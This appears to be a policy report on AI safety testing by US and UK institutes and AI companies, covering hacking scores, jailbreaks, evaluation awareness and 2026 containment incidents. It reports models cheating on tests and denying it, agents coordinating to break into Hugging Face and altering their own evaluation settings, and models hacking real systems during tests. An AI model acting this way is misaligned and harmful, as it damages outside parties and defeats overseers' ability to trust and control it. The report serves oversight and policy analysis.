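Neither Sonnet nor OpenAI's o1 was a large advance in hacking. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography challenges that none had.

The scores also seem to depend heavily on how the testers set up the test. On the British hacking challenges, no model scored above 36% in the Sonnet exercise, but one of the same models scored 46% a few weeks later, when it was tested as a comparison for o1. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving other AI models, but the best score was 49% when it was among the comparison models for o1. The summaries don't explain these changes. The testers may have changed the tasks or the software that lets a model use tools, or left some comparison models out of some tests.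 Changes of eight or ten points are as large as most of the gaps between models in the table, so a law that set a pass mark would also have to specify the test conditions.

Only the American institute published its biology results. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models but usually much worse than human experts. When the testers gave it specialized biology software, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts'. The same software improved o1's results, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testers who examine a model alone may therefore underestimate what a user could do with it and other tools.

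The most worrying result concerned Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most attempts succeeded. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes cautioned that a company may have other protections and that these results alone could not determine the model's risk. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model, and neither reported any change made because of the tests.

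The institutes called their findings preliminary and said only that they had access for "a limited period." The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their software to compensate, but warned that a better-optimized version might do better on many tests. They published the Sonnet results 28 days after that model's release and the o1 results 13 days after o1's.

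### Chinese models, tested after release

CAISI's published evaluations since September 2025 have mainly compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones. The table gives results from five reports on models that were already public.

| Chinese model | CAISI's report | Hacking result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
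| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | 40% on one set of challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About 32% on a harder set, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | 21% on a test of building attacks, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 | September 17, 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, these agents sent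 fraudulent emails and gave away login details.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used CAISI's report to declare that "American AI dominates." CAISI's choice of subjects suited that message, since the center published much more about the weaknesses of foreign products than about those of American ones. Customers could still use the findings, particularly companies considering building an agent on a cheap Chinese model.

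CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro makes the best published case for independent testing. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so DeepSeek could not have picked the tests that suited its model. Some of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on their answers.

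To estimate the eight-month gap, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use to compare students who take an exam. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then fitted the scores to the results, using an ability scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds about 14 times better, so it would have about a 61% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 10% chance of solving. A single score is convenient for tracking progress but can hide a dangerous strength in one subject, so CAISI also gave the results for each benchmark.

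CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that testing safeguards only with openly malicious requests can make them look much stronger than they are. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building attacks but did not state a malicious purpose.

The same assessment includes scores for three American models. Mythos Preview scored highest at building attacks, with 57%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 38%. CAISI had switched off the protections around the models but not the refusals they had learned in training, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

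In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, and called the results preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network, but TechInformed points out that the network had a deliberate route for an attacker, had no defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on the test of building attacks, but it did not get as far as running code of its choice in any of the test's 41 tasks. The best comparison models did so in about 20. The assessment shows that the model could carry out an attack under easy conditions, but it does not show how often the model would succeed against a company with active defenses.

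These tests of GLM-5.3 came too late to prevent its release, but they can still help defenders decide what to repair first. According to NIST, Z.ai released the model on August 14, and CAISI published its assessment 34 days later. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published its own tests on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

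### What changed because of a test

Government testers have helped companies repair specific weaknesses. CAISI and the British institute tested several versions of a system Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks before the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its protections. Because the testers saw successive versions, they could check whether a repair had worked.

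OpenAI described another case in "Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems" (September 2025). CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, they could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the weaknesses in the version already on sale.

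*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The count gives little indication of how serious the problems were or how many the companies fixed. But both the count and Anthropic's account suggest that testers are good at finding faults in safeguards, and companies can often repair these faults without retraining the model.

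Companies' own tests have had larger effects on releases. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos Preview, and in September 2026 OpenAI went further by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

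This is the clearest public case of a test stopping a release. OpenAI tested for a kind of danger that most government tests have barely covered, and found it before customers had the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November instead, so the public waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new flagship.

The decision gives some support to people who trust companies to test themselves. But OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and it could have released the model without breaking any federal testing law. A testing mandate with no pass mark would also have let OpenAI choose whether to release it. The public can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would make the same decision if a rival were about to launch something better.

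### Short tests and restricted access

Testers with little time will find common faults more easily than rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If customers hold a million conversations a day after release, the fault will appear about 100 times daily.

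Testers may have missed a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. The government helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but Amazon researchers reportedly got past those safeguards, and export controls followed in June 2026. The earlier testers may not have found the method, or they may have seen something similar and thought it unimportant.

Limiting how much text a model can process during a test can also make it look safer than it is. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI set the same limit for every model on each hacking challenge. That makes the comparison fair, but a criminal with money could pay to let a model keep trying. The scores are therefore better read as minimum estimates of what the models can do.

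British testers have recently had trouble getting access to models at all. Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

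Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and that its larger budget and record of finding vulnerabilities did not protect its access. CAISI's access could shrink in the same way. This risk is better evidence for a testing mandate than any of the published scores, because even an excellent tester can't find flaws in a model it never receives.

### Models that recognize a test

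A test predicts how a model will behave with customers only if the model behaves similarly in both situations, and models can often tell the two apart. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at distinguishing them and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it suspected it was being tested.

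A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, but even a small difference could mislead a tester. Suppose Alder's model Larch ignores its instructions in one of every 1,000 conversations that look like tests and in 20 of every 1,000 others. A tester who held 1,000 conversations that looked like tests would expect to see one violation, while customers would see about 20 in the same number of conversations. A model might also do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which would make it look less capable than it is.

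Evidence from 2026 suggests that some models get good scores in ways their testers did not intend. The British institute checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, whereas testers usually worry that a model is hiding abilities. Testers also can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated, so they need records of what it did.

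A model's belief that it is being tested can be dangerous. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026, its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

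Testers can make a test more like ordinary use, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also compare its behavior in the test with its behavior after release, but that comparison comes too late to protect the first customers. More realistic tests can also be riskier. The British institute gave agents internet access in a hacking test to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute described the incident and its response in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

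### Danger during the test itself

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened before any release decision. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

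OpenAI's own computers were also at risk. On July 19, five agents used the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account in "AI #195" (November 2026). An agent that can change the settings of its own test can make the result unreliable as well as weaken the company's security.

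Neither a rule requiring a test before public release nor a release licence would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was already testing, and the test gave the agents the opportunity to break in. California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A lawsuit may make companies more careful with later tests, but it cannot contain an attack already under way.

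Anthropic's four incidents also occurred during hacking tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing," August 2026) and The Indian Express ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI," September 2026).

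It also would not disappear if the government did the testing, as the British incident showed. After that incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed their design. It announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its evaluations. A bill requiring an American agency to test every frontier model would create many more such tests, so the agency would need the same protections before it started.

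The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA applies to training and testing as well as later use. It advises companies to give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in security settings. It also recommends testing those controls before relying on them, and covers near misses, in which an agent could easily have caused an incident but didn't. The advice closely fits the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies don't have to follow it.

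### Longer access and earlier review

Giving testers more time is the simplest response, and it would help most with faults that take skill to find and less with very rare ones. If testers had three times as long and held 3,000 conversations instead of 1,000, their chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would rise from about 10% to 26%, so they would still probably miss it. Evaluators who work inside a company, as some now do at Anthropic and OpenAI, can make better use of the time than testers who see only the model.

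Continuous testing, which Senator Cantwell's framework calls for, would find dangerous abilities sooner. If Alder trained Larch for 90 days and the model became able to hack hospitals on day 30, a single test at the end would reveal this on day 90, while weekly tests would reveal it on day 35. Continuous testing would also catch changes that a company makes after release. But each hacking test of a capable model is another chance for something to go wrong, so more frequent testing makes containment more important.

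A review before internal use covers a period that rules that apply only at release leave out. A company's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before customers do, and may let it write code or run experiments. If the model is deceptive or exceeds its instructions, it can do damage inside the company even if it is never released.

OpenAI adopted such a review in 2026, after two pauses. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI (November 2026), in "Managing frontier AI risk," set out the rules that followed:

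- a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release
- staff must write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe
- training of frontier models runs without live internet access
- the company's strongest models continually test the containment
- a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt

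The review before staff use would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were still being evaluated. The containment rules address the cause more directly. Even the halt system depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. If 1,200 agents each took one action a second, they would take 42,000 actions in the 35 seconds after the order to halt, in addition to any they took before it.

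OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, a delay that a less careful rival could avoid. OpenAI also wrote these requirements itself and can relax them. The SAFE AI Act would put a similar check into law by requiring government tests before internal deployment. The bill would still need strict rules for the tests themselves, since a model can break out before the evaluators finish.
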